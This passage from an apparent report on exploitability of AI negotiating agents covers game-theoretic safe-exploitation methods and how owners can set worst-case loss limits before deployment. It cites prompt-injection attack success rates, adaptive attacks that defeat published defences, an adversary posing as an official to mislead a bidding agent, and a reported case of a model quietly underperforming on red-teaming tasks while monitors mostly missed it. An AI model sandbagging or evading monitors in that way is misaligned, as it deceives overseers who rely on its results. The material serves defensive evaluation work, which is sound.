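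That ranking makes sense for choosing a good negotiator, but it doesn't show an owner whether their own agent revealed its limits. The organisers have released the transcripts, so an analyst could find each agent's worst result against any opponent. Those results would need checking in new negotiations, because the worst of several hundred single meetings partly reflects bad luck. The tournament also consisted only of one-off negotiations. Its organisers expect that agents that remember past dealings might behave differently, since an exploited partner could refuse to deal again.

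## Agents that adapt to their opponents

An agent can win more from a weak opponent by adjusting to its mistakes, but the adjustment makes the agent exploitable. Suppose player 1 in the High/Low game starts with the equilibrium strategy and, after every 100 hands, switches to the best response to player 2's play in those hands. Player 2 begins by calling every bet, which loses no extra chips against the equilibrium bluffing rate. Player 1 therefore stops bluffing. Player 2 then folds to every bet, and player 1 wins nothing instead of 1/3 of a chip per hand. Player 1 reacts to the folding by bluffing with every Low card, so player 2 goes back to calling and again holds player 1 to zero. Player 2 can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

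Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, call this the "being taught and exploited" problem, a name they trace to a 2007 paper by Sandholm.

### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a way to use a model of the opponent without relying on it completely. The model might come from playing an earlier release of the same program, which the developer may since have improved. The agent solves a modified game:

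1. Before each hand, a random draw that the agent can't see decides how the opponent will play.
2. With probability *p*, the opponent must follow the model, σ<sub>fix</sub>.
3. With probability 1 − *p*, the opponent may use any strategy.
4. The agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is its *restricted Nash response*.

When *p* is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, the agent exploits the model but must account for an opponent who could exploit it in return.

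Johanson and colleagues proved that this compromise is efficient. Let ε be the exploitability of the restricted response σ₁. The free opponent plays a best response to σ₁, so the agent earns

$$p\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)(v_1-\varepsilon).$$

Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least *v*₁ − ε against the free opponent. If it also earned more than σ₁ against the modelled opponent, it would earn more in the modified game, and σ₁ would not be an equilibrium strategy there. So no strategy at least as safe as σ₁ earns more against the modelled opponent.

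The High/Low game shows the trade-off when the model is a player 2 who always calls.

| Probability of bluffing on Low | Gain over the game value if the model is right | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Player 1 risks twice as much as it stands to gain, so bluffing less is worthwhile only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. The restricted response therefore stays at the equilibrium until *p* reaches 2/3, then switches to never bluffing. In a larger game, different mistakes become worth exploiting at different values of *p*. Johanson and colleagues found that in limit hold'em, the response could make its first gains against the model with little increase in its own exploitability, and that giving up a little profit against the model could make it far less exploitable.

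They built approximate best responses and restricted responses to seven poker programs, usually after observing each program for 5 million hands. For the restricted responses, they chose *p* to give an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g. The table shows winnings in mbb/g for four of the modelled programs. The averages cover the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Modelled program | Best response, against the model's program | Best response, average against the others | Restricted response, against the model's program | Restricted response, average against the others | Near-equilibrium program, against the model's program |
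|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

Even a small error in the opponent model can reduce how much a best response wins. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb/g from S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 mbb/g from S1239, and the restricted response to S1239 won 111.

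Johanson and colleagues also tested a program that chose among four of these counter-strategies according to their results during a match. Against two competition programs that nobody had modelled, it won more than the near-equilibrium program when choosing among restricted responses, but did poorly when choosing among best responses.

The limit of 100 mbb/g applied only inside a simplified model of hold'em, so the restricted responses could lose more in the full game. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* extends the idea to general-sum games by adding a safety margin that sets how much risk the agent will accept.

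### Risking only past winnings

A restricted response can lose up to its full exploitability on every hand. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012; longer version 2015) set a stricter standard, under which the agent must expect to earn at least the game value per round over a whole match, against any opponent. An earlier paper had conjectured that no agent could exploit opponents and still meet this standard, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

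The solution is to risk only what the opponent has already given away. The agent keeps an account, *k*, and repeats these steps:

1. It starts with *k* at zero.
2. It estimates the opponent's strategy from earlier rounds.
3. Among all strategies with an exploitability of at most *k*, it plays the one that earns the most against the estimate.
4. It then updates the account according to the opponent's action *a*<sub>t</sub>:

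$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_1(\sigma_t,a_t)-v_1.$$

The strategy σ<sub>t</sub> can fall short of the game value by at most *k*<sub>t</sub>, so the account never drops below zero. Adding up the updates over *n* rounds gives an expected total of *nv*₁ + *k*<sub>n+1</sub>, which is at least *nv*₁.

Suppose the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who has a fourth option, "pass", which always gives the agent 1 point. The game value is zero. In round one, the agent chooses each action with equal probability, and its rock beats the opponent's scissors. The account stays at zero because scissors breaks even on average against an equal mix. In round two, the opponent passes, which raises the account to 1. The agent can now play rock with certainty in round three, which wins if the opponent plays scissors again. If the opponent plays paper instead, the agent loses only the point it received for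 the pass, the account returns to zero, and the agent goes back to the equal mix.

When the account is empty, only mistakes that lose money to an equilibrium player add to it. Researchers call these mistakes *gifts*. Some weak opponents never make any, such as one who always calls in the High/Low game. Under this rule, player 1 could never start exploiting that opponent, however long the match. Hidden cards also make gifts harder to count. If player 1 folds a High card without showing it, player 2 has received a gift but can't safely count it, because as far as player 2 knows, the card might have been Low.

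The method also needs an equilibrium strategy to start from. Jeary and Turrini point out that in games as large as no-limit hold'em, programs have to use an equilibrium of a simplified game instead. Such a program may lose more than the account allows even before it starts to adapt.

### Adaptation Safety

Ge and colleagues respond to this problem by changing the baseline. They start from the agent's existing strategy, or *blueprint*, σ, and call a method *adaptation safe* if the strategy σ′ that it produces always satisfies

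$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma')\le\mathrm{expl}(\sigma).$$

Suppose player 1 is imperfectly trained, and its blueprint strategy for the High/Low game bluffs with half of the Low cards. This strategy has an exploitability of 1/12. An adapted strategy that bluffs with a quarter of the Low cards has the same exploitability, but against an opponent who always calls, it earns 3/8 of a chip per hand, while the blueprint earns 1/4. By adapting to this opponent, player 1 gains 1/8 of a chip per hand without lowering its worst-case result.

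Ge and colleagues give a similar example from rock-paper-scissors. The blueprint plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, so it loses 1/4 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays scissors. If the agent instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, it wins 1/4 of a point per round from that opponent, and its exploitability is still 1/4.

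They argue that the older standard is too strict for large games. An agent with an exploitable blueprint fails that standard whether or not it adapts, so not adapting reduces its profit without making it safe.

But Adaptation Safety guarantees little if the blueprint is poor. For example, any of the no-limit competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested could adapt in a way that loses four times as much as folding every hand and still satisfy the definition.

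Two strategies with the same exploitability can also differ in how easily an opponent finds the weakness. An opponent may need a long search to exploit a flaw in the blueprint, but one who deliberately provoked an adaptation already has a good idea of what changed and how to profit from it.

Adaptation Safety can also be stricter than the older standard. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, an adaptation-safe agent can switch only to other equilibrium strategies, even after the opponent has made large gifts. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method would let the agent risk what it won from those gifts. Adaptation Safety is a reasonable minimum test of whether adaptation makes an agent worse, but an owner still needs to know how exploitable the blueprint is.

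Ge and colleagues also built OX-Search, a method that meets the standard. When play reaches a new stage, the agent recalculates its strategy for the rest of the hand. Whatever cards the opponent holds, the new strategy must not let the opponent earn more than it could against the blueprint. Within that constraint, the agent concentrates on the cards that are most likely according to its model. The agent uses the model only to interpret what the opponent has done so far, and the calculation assumes perfect play from then on.

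In Leduc Hold'em and a larger poker game, OX-Search remained less exploitable than the blueprint even when its opponent model was badly wrong. A version of the restricted Nash response became more exploitable as the model's errors grew, although it won more in Leduc when the errors were small. The opponents were all close to an equilibrium, and the methods' winnings differed by at most about 20 mbb/g, so these tests provide little evidence of how much the methods would win against very weak opponents.

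### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate the search for a profitable strategy from the test of its safety. Their method, CS-RNR, calculates the exploitability of each new strategy before using it and rejects any that exceeds a budget chosen in advance. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
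2. It compares these frequencies with equilibrium play. It treats a difference as real only if a confidence interval, designed to remain valid under repeated checking, lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a cautious model from the smallest deviations that fit the intervals.
4. It calculates a restricted response to the model, using a version that mixes modelled and free play at every decision instead of once per hand.
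5. It calculates an exact best response to the complete candidate strategy.
6. If the candidate's exploitability is within the budget, the agent plays it unchanged until the next check. Otherwise, it tries a lower value of *p*, down to the equilibrium strategy if necessary.

A wrong model can reduce the agent's profit, but it can't raise the expected loss above the budget, because the safety check doesn't use the model. The guarantee also holds against an opponent who knows the agent's current strategy and adapts to it. But the budget applies to each hand, so with a budget of 0.15 chips, the agent could lose an average of 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method wouldn't let its expected result fall below the game value.

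Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc Hold'em against 24 fixed opponents, with ten runs of 800 hands each. Twelve opponents made one or two obvious blunders, and twelve deviated slightly from the equilibrium throughout. The table shows each method's average gain over the game value in the final fifth of the hands and the exploitability of the worst strategy it played, both in chips per hand.

| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Worst exploitability |
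|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Full best response, used only after trial hands confirm a profit | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | not reported |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

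The method that played a full best response half the time used the same model as CS-RNR and earned slightly more, but its worst exploitability was 13.6 times the budget. A best response to a model near the equilibrium tends to pick one action wherever several are almost equally good, which makes it very exploitable, and playing it half the time only halves the potential loss. None of the 24 opponents took advantage of this, so the method would have ranked above CS-RNR in a comparison of average winnings.

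The restricted response with a fixed *p* also stayed within the budget without any check, so most of the safety in this comparison came from the restricted response itself. The check matters because nobody knows in advance which value of *p* will be safe. On a subset of the opponents, fixing *p* at 0.7 produced a strategy with an exploitability of 0.248.

Li and Huang then had adaptive opponents attack the agent over 36,000 hands in three games, and no expected loss exceeded the calculated bound. That bound follows directly from the definition of exploitability, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. A more informative test compared versions of the agent with and without the budget. In Leduc, an opponent that pretended to be weak and then switched to a best response won 1.25 chips per hand from the version without a budget and 0.009 from the version with one.

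The agent's caution makes it slow to profit from small mistakes. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent requires about 1,000 observations of the relevant situations, but there are only tens of them in 800 hands. In a separate test of longer matches, CS-RNR began exploiting one of the twelve slightly flawed opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing from three opponents with blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because those blunders occurred in situations that were too rare for the agent to confirm them.

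The exact exploitability check took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but no computer could perform it for no-limit hold'em. A trained adversary can't replace the check, because its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, and approving a strategy requires an upper bound.

### StratFormer's measured trade-off

StratFormer, the neural network that keeps running counts of its opponent's actions, has no such check. During training, Caen and colleagues rewarded it for imitating a blend of the equilibrium strategy and a best response to the current opponent. The equilibrium strategy's weight in the blend was 0.35 against an equilibrium opponent, and fell steadily to zero as the opponent's exploitability rose to 0.40 big blinds per hand.

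Averaged over twelve test opponents, StratFormer won 0.106 more big blinds per hand than the equilibrium table did on the same deals. About two-thirds of that gain came from the wildest opponent, and the average gain over the other eleven was 0.041. StratFormer did better than the table against eight opponents and worse against four. Its worst result was 0.171 below the table, against an opponent who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues attribute this result to excessive bluffing.

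Playing against an equilibrium opponent is a poor test of exploitability. In the High/Low game, a player who never bluffs does as well against an equilibrium opponent as anyone can, yet loses 1/3 of a chip per hand to a best response. Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer's small shortfall against equilibrium play as near-equilibrium safety, but that result doesn't show that StratFormer is hard to exploit.

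A proper test would look for the opponent that wins the most from StratFormer over a whole match. It might play wildly at first to distort the counts, then exploit how StratFormer responds to them. This is an obvious attack to try because StratFormer's training targets for wild opponents were pure best responses. Caen and colleagues list as future work both formal limits on deviation and opponents who change strategy during a match.

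### Agents that keep learning

Some agents also update their weights or instructions after release, so a test of one version doesn't cover the next. What stays fixed is the *learning rule*, which determines how past experience changes the agent's strategy. An analyst can treat the whole period of use as one long game and measure the rule's average loss over *n* rounds:

$$\mathrm{expl}_n(L)=v_1-\min_{\tau}\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}u_1(\sigma_t,\tau_t)\Big].$$

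Here σ<sub>t</sub> is the strategy that rule *L* produces from the earlier rounds, and τ ranges over every way the opponent could play the full sequence, including losing on purpose early. The player who switched strategy every 100 hands began at an equilibrium, so a test before release would have found an exploitability of zero. But over a long match, its learning rule makes it lose nearly 1/3 of a chip per hand.

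An agent can be exploitable even if each of its actions comes from an equilibrium strategy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* warns of programs that recalculate an equilibrium during play and take their next action from it. Suppose a player privately sees the letter A or B, with equal probability, and must then choose heads or tails while an opponent tries to guess the choice. Choosing heads on A and tails on B is an equilibrium strategy, and so is the reverse. A program that uses the first strategy whenever it sees A and the second whenever it sees B will always choose heads.

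*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) presents a learning rule that guarantees essentially the game value against any opponent and still profits from weak ones. In its experiments, a standard learning algorithm always lost money to a fixed strategy very close to the equilibrium, but the new rule won steadily. Because the new rule plays cautiously, it was sometimes slower to start exploiting its opponent.

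An adversary can also influence how a learning agent develops. In *opponent shaping*, a player chooses its actions partly for their effect on its opponent's learning. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) with two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters.

The copies played simple games with two actions each, in episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every episode to increase its own reward. The shaper also saw a count of all earlier outcomes, and it updated only after five episodes, so its training favored actions that increased its reward by changing how the learner later played. After training, each pair played 100 games.

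| Game | Two ordinary learners, average for each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The shaper cooperated often enough at first to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The learner ended up with 0.10 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. In chicken, where a crash is the worst outcome for both players, the shaper drove straight until the learner swerved regularly.

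Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with a value of zero, so the learner's loss of 0.99 per round is a lower bound on the exploitability of its final strategy. The players matched on heads about as often as on tails, so the learner chose each side about half the time, but its choices were still almost perfectly predictable.

Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier play wasn't enough to produce these results. The shaper also succeeded against learners that started with different habits. In the stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to choose the riskier action, shaping helped both sides. When the researchers changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma to favour mutual cooperation, the shaper taught the learner to cooperate too, and the learner's average reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

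The experiments used one small model and limited players to one-word moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that conversation might strengthen or weaken the effect. The learner also trained entirely on games against the shaper. If a company updated one agent on records from thousands of customers, each customer would have much less influence, unless one of them controlled many accounts.

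## Worst-case limits as a condition of deployment

To decide whether to use an agent, its owner or a regulator can set in advance an exploitability limit, the largest worst-case loss they will accept. A *deployment gate* then keeps the agent out of use until it passes a stated test against that limit.

### The parts of a gate

A limit of \$40 per deal means little until the owner has also decided who may attack the agent, for how long, and how certain the tester has to be. Suppose a company wants an agent to buy spare parts in about 10,000 deals a year. (The company and all its figures are invented.) Its gate could have these parts:

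| Part | What the owner decides | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target version | Which model, prompt, tools, settings and surrounding code the test covers | The release it plans to use, including its price checks |
| Permitted adversary | What the adversary may know and do | Any supplier who can send text, knows the prompt and can practise on a copy |
| Attack budget | How much searching and how many attempts the adversary gets | 1,000 practice deals, then 15 attempts |
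| Loss measure | What counts as a loss, and compared with what | Dollars lost compared with buying from the usual supplier |
| Limit | The largest acceptable average loss | \$40 per hostile deal |
| Confidence level | How certain the tester must be | 95 percent |
| Consequence of failure | What happens next | People approve every deal until a repaired version passes |

The agent passes if the evidence supports, at the chosen confidence level,

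$$\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(\sigma,\tau)\big]\le\lambda,$$

where σ is the target's strategy, 𝒯 is the set of opponents that the permitted adversary could find within the budget, ℓ is the loss in one deal and λ is the limit. In a two-player zero-sum game, if 𝒯 contains every possible opponent and ℓ is the shortfall from the game value, the left side is the exploitability of σ.

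In published tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in an agent's input), success rates vary widely with the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts allowed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A deployment condition therefore has to specify the whole system, because a result for the model alone could overstate or understate the risk.

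Whether an agent passes can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. The attacker's success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. With a limit of 5 percent, the agent would pass if attackers had one attempt and fail if they had ten. The tester can't calculate the later figures from the first one. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The measured rate was only 63 percent, so some situations must resist repeated attacks better than others.

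The loss measure needs a rule for invalid outputs. When Wang and colleagues searched for profitable adversaries in bargaining games, they excluded every episode in which a player's output didn't correspond to a legal action. That makes sense in a study of bargaining, but a deployment gate should count such episodes if the agent being tested produced the invalid output, because an adversary who can make the agent malfunction can delay its owner's purchases.

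An agent that fails to meet a worst-case limit may still be useful with less authority. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, since a person who reviews a less autonomous agent's output can catch its mistakes. The company's agent could draft offers for an employee to approve, or make only small purchases.

### A limit based on a lifetime of poker

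Poker researchers needed a worst-case limit to decide when they could call a game solved. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues had a strategy for two-player limit hold'em that was close to an equilibrium but not exact. In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, they counted it as a solution if a human lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from an exact one.

They imagined an opponent who plays a best response without a single mistake, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That amounts to

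$$n=200\times12\times365\times70=61{,}320{,}000\ \text{hands}.$$

The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over *n* hands has a standard deviation of 5/√*n*. A normally distributed average falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in 20. The opponent therefore has at least a 5 percent chance of finishing the lifetime without a profit if the strategy's exploitability is no more than

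$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}}\approx0.00105\ \text{big blinds per hand},$$

or about 1 mbb/g. Their strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Finding it took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, or about 900 years of work for a single processor core. Bowling and colleagues confirmed the figure with an exact best-response calculation, so it doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked for an adversary.

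This standard measures whether anyone could detect the weakness, not whether the owner could afford it. Over the 61 million hands, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, which is hard to distinguish from luck only because the lifetime total has a standard deviation of about 39,000.

The standard also depends on how many hands the strategy plays. A thousand copies of a program would play a human lifetime of hands in less than a month. Over 70 years, their pooled results could reveal an exploitability of about 0.03 mbb/g. With few observations, the standard permits large losses. If results have a standard deviation of \$500 per deal and the agent makes only 100 deals, the same calculation gives a limit of \$82 per deal. The standard is therefore better suited to claims that a game has been solved than to decisions about someone's money.

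### A limit based on what the owner can lose

An owner can instead start from the total loss that would be acceptable. If *T* is the tolerated loss per year, *N* is the number of deals and *h* is the share with hostile counterparts, the limit per hostile deal is

$$\lambda=\frac{T}{Nh}.$$

In the invented example, the company is willing to lose \$20,000 a year to hostile suppliers and expects 5 percent of its 10,000 deals to be hostile. That makes 500 hostile deals, so the limit is a loss of \$40 per hostile deal.

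The 5 percent figure is for an agent that nobody yet knows how to exploit. Once a supplier finds a profitable trick, others can copy it, as Go players did after the attack on KataGo became public. If a known weakness raises the hostile share to 50 percent, the same \$20,000 must cover 5,000 deals, and the limit drops to \$4 per deal.

The limit the company should use depends on how quickly it would notice a problem. Suppose a weakness becomes known during the year, and half of the deals are hostile for one month before the company repairs the agent. That would mean about 875 hostile deals, which gives a limit of about \$23. If the company needed only a week, the limit would be about \$34, so good monitoring can make a more exploitable agent acceptable.

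The formula limits only the average loss, so losses in a given year can be higher. Suppose a hostile deal costs \$400 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average loss per hostile deal is \$40, but total losses would exceed \$20,000 in nearly half of all years. To stay within \$20,000 in 19 years out of 20, the company would have to reduce that average to about \$32.

### What evidence supports a pass

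One successful adversary is enough to fail an agent. If the limit is \$40 per deal and an adversary costs the company an average of \$60 per deal in fresh tests, with a margin of error of \$10, the agent has failed. An average of \$45 with the same margin is inconclusive, because the true loss could be below \$40.

To meet a worst-case limit, an agent needs an upper bound on its loss that holds against every permitted adversary. In small games, an exact best-response calculation provides this bound, as it does for Li and Huang's poker agent. A trained adversary provides only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an agent doesn't meet the limit just because that adversary fails to exploit it.

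Failed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted to each defence, their success rates exceeded 90 percent against most of them.

Even an attack designed for a particular defence may be weak. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks an agent's actions against a list of permissions, with a small language model as the agent. Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, while an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the fixed attacks, so the best attack must succeed at least as often as those do. The lower figure therefore reflects a poor attack or sampling noise. The researchers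 treat their result as one small data point and note that stronger, optimised attacks remain untested.

An automated adversary may also perform below its ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed when OpenAI used it to look for weaknesses, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A vulnerable agent could look safe to a tester who relied on such an adversary. Planting known flaws in the target would help reveal the underperformance, unless the model found the planted flaws and held back only on the real ones.

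Suppose an adversary completes 600 fresh negotiations without causing a loss. If it causes a loss with probability *p* in each negotiation, and the negotiations are independent, the chance of 600 clean results is (1 − *p*)<sup>600</sup>. This chance is below 5 percent when *p* is above about 0.5 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on *p* for that adversary is about 0.5 percent. For *n* clean negotiations, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

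The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3 percent. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who looks for a new method, because that attacker isn't drawing from the same set of attacks.

A bound on how often the agent loses money also bounds its average loss only if the owner knows the largest possible loss. If the company's agent can lose at most \$1,000 in a deal, a loss rate of 0.5 percent means an average loss of at most \$5 per deal. That is within the \$40 limit but not the \$4 limit, which would require about 750 clean trials. If a single deal could cost any amount, no number of clean trials would bound the average loss.

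Testers also have to run enough trials against each adversary separately. Ten adversaries with 60 clean trials each add up to 600, but the bound for any one of them is still about 5 percent. The average loss rates that Huang and colleagues report have the same limitation. Testers need many clean trials even when they single out the best adversary. Wang and colleagues' 20 fresh episodes were enough to confirm large losses, but 20 clean episodes would leave a bound of 14 percent.

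The rules for repeating a test matter as much as its length. The table compares an agent whose true loss rate is right at a 0.5 percent limit with one whose true rate is 0.1 percent, assuming independent trials against one adversary.

| Test | Chance of passing at 0.5 percent | Chance of passing at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 600 trials with no losses | 5% | 55% |
| The same test, with up to ten tries | 40% | nearly 100% |
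| 2,000 trials with at most four losses | 3% | 95% |

If an owner keeps retesting a failed agent without changing it, an eventual pass is mostly luck. But a single test that allows no losses rejects the better agent almost half the time. A longer test that allows a few losses makes both errors less likely, provided the tester sets the length and the number of allowed losses in advance.

### Testing again after a change

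A pass covers only the tested version. If the company rewrites the prompt or adds a tool, or its supplier updates the model, the adversary faces a different agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend regular retesting even without such changes, because databases, data formats and other parts of the agent's environment also change.

After a patch, the tester should first run the old adversary, since a repair that doesn't stop the known attack has failed. But KataGo's developers found that stopping the known attack proves little, so each patched version also needs a newly trained adversary. It makes sense to start one search from the old adversary, which may need only a small change to succeed again, and another from scratch. Both searches need at least the original budget, because otherwise a lower loss could just reflect a shorter search.

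For future work, Wang and colleagues propose alternating between improving the agent and training a new adversary against it, measuring the agent's losses each time. This would show whether the losses keep shrinking or just come from a different weakness.

Developers can tune an agent to a test that is used repeatedly, and if they know a fixed list of attacks, they can train directly against it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Newly trained adversaries are harder to prepare for because their attacks don't exist before the test. A developer could still tune an agent to a familiar search method, so testers should use several methods and leave the final test to someone outside the development team.

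Piche and colleagues spent about \$300 training one adversary, which would be reasonable for a company that risks \$20,000 a year. Skilled human attackers would cost more. For an agent that handles a few cheap purchases, any serious search for exploits may cost more than the losses it could prevent, so a strict spending cap would make more sense.

### Limits enforced in code

An owner who makes large losses impossible has an upper bound on the agent's losses without having to find its worst adversary. In Wang and colleagues' division of 100 units, for example, ordinary software outside the language model could have rejected every agreement that gave the target less than its cost of 30, which would have prevented GPT-OSS-120B from settling for 5. The bound holds even if the adversary controls every word of the output, so the tester doesn't need to know which messages would persuade the model.

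An adversary could still take 70 units and leave the target with 30, which only covers its cost. Raising the floor to 40 would guarantee a profit of 10 on every deal, but the target would lose every deal in which the other side did not offer at least 40.

Narisetty and colleagues take three requirements for such checks from older computer security. The software must check every action, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Checking every action is hard for a price limit, because an adversary that can't change the price may instead add a delivery charge, reduce the quantity or make cancellation expensive. The check therefore has to cover the total value of the contract.

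The check must also take its figures from a reliable source. In one of Wang and colleagues' auctions, the adversary posed as an official and claimed that the bids were in units of \$10. The check should read the submitted amount, because the model's own account of the bid could repeat the mistake.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, take all pricing decisions away from the language model. Their agent negotiates with trucking companies for a freight broker. Each load has a minimum rate, a target rate and a maximum rate, above which the broker walks away. A formula sets the offers, and the language model only puts them into words. If the target doesn't change during the talks, the offer in round *t* of *T* is

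$$r_{\min}+\left(\frac tT\right)^{1/\beta}(r_{\text{target}}-r_{\min}),\qquad \beta=\frac3s,$$

where *s* is the percentage gap between the minimum and the target. With a gap of 1 percent, the broker has moved 79 percent of the way to its target halfway through the talks. With a gap of 7.5 percent, it has moved only 18 percent of the way. A further rule prevents the broker from withdrawing an offer if its target changes.

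In 3,375 simulated negotiations, this approach reached agreement about as often, and saved about as much, as a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices. A trucking company can't get a higher offer by arguing, but one that learned the formula would refuse every offer until the last round, when the broker offers its full target. The broker would still never pay more than its maximum rate, but it would keep paying more than necessary. The simulated companies each followed one of five scripted styles or were played by language models, so the tests don't measure how much a specially trained opponent could gain.

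Fixed limits can also lose deals. One scripted company walked away if the broker's offers had not covered 60 percent of the price range by round eight. Those offers stopped at the broker's target, which started at the middle of the range, so this company would normally leave unless the target rose.

Software can limit the length of a negotiation in a similar way. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), fixed rules stopped repetitive or deadlocked conversations after three or four messages and kept costs down in every version tested. A second language model would have been a less dependable check. One test had a hidden requirement for particular wording, which the negotiating model tended to paraphrase. A judge built from the same model approved four out of five messages, whereas a simple text search would have caught the missing words.

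### What developers and regulators require

AI developers publish some of the measurements that a deployment gate would need. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for resistance to prompt injection before releasing it in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. Against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, they succeeded 16.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

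Outside testers now publish comparable results. Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 model releases, with tests for prompt injection, dangerous assistance and cheating on tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

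These reports specify a model, a kind of attack and a number of attempts. A buyer who wanted to use them as a condition of deployment would still have to set a limit and decide what happens when a model exceeds it. The buyer would also have to estimate the losses from successful attacks, since one might waste a few cents and another might empty an account.

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds mostly for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, call for stronger safeguards when a model could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A weak model can be far below all these thresholds and still sell its owner's goods at a loss. Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, but they don't license them for sale.

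Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist people who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It sets no numerical limit on losses. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the company's purchasing agent would probably fall outside it.

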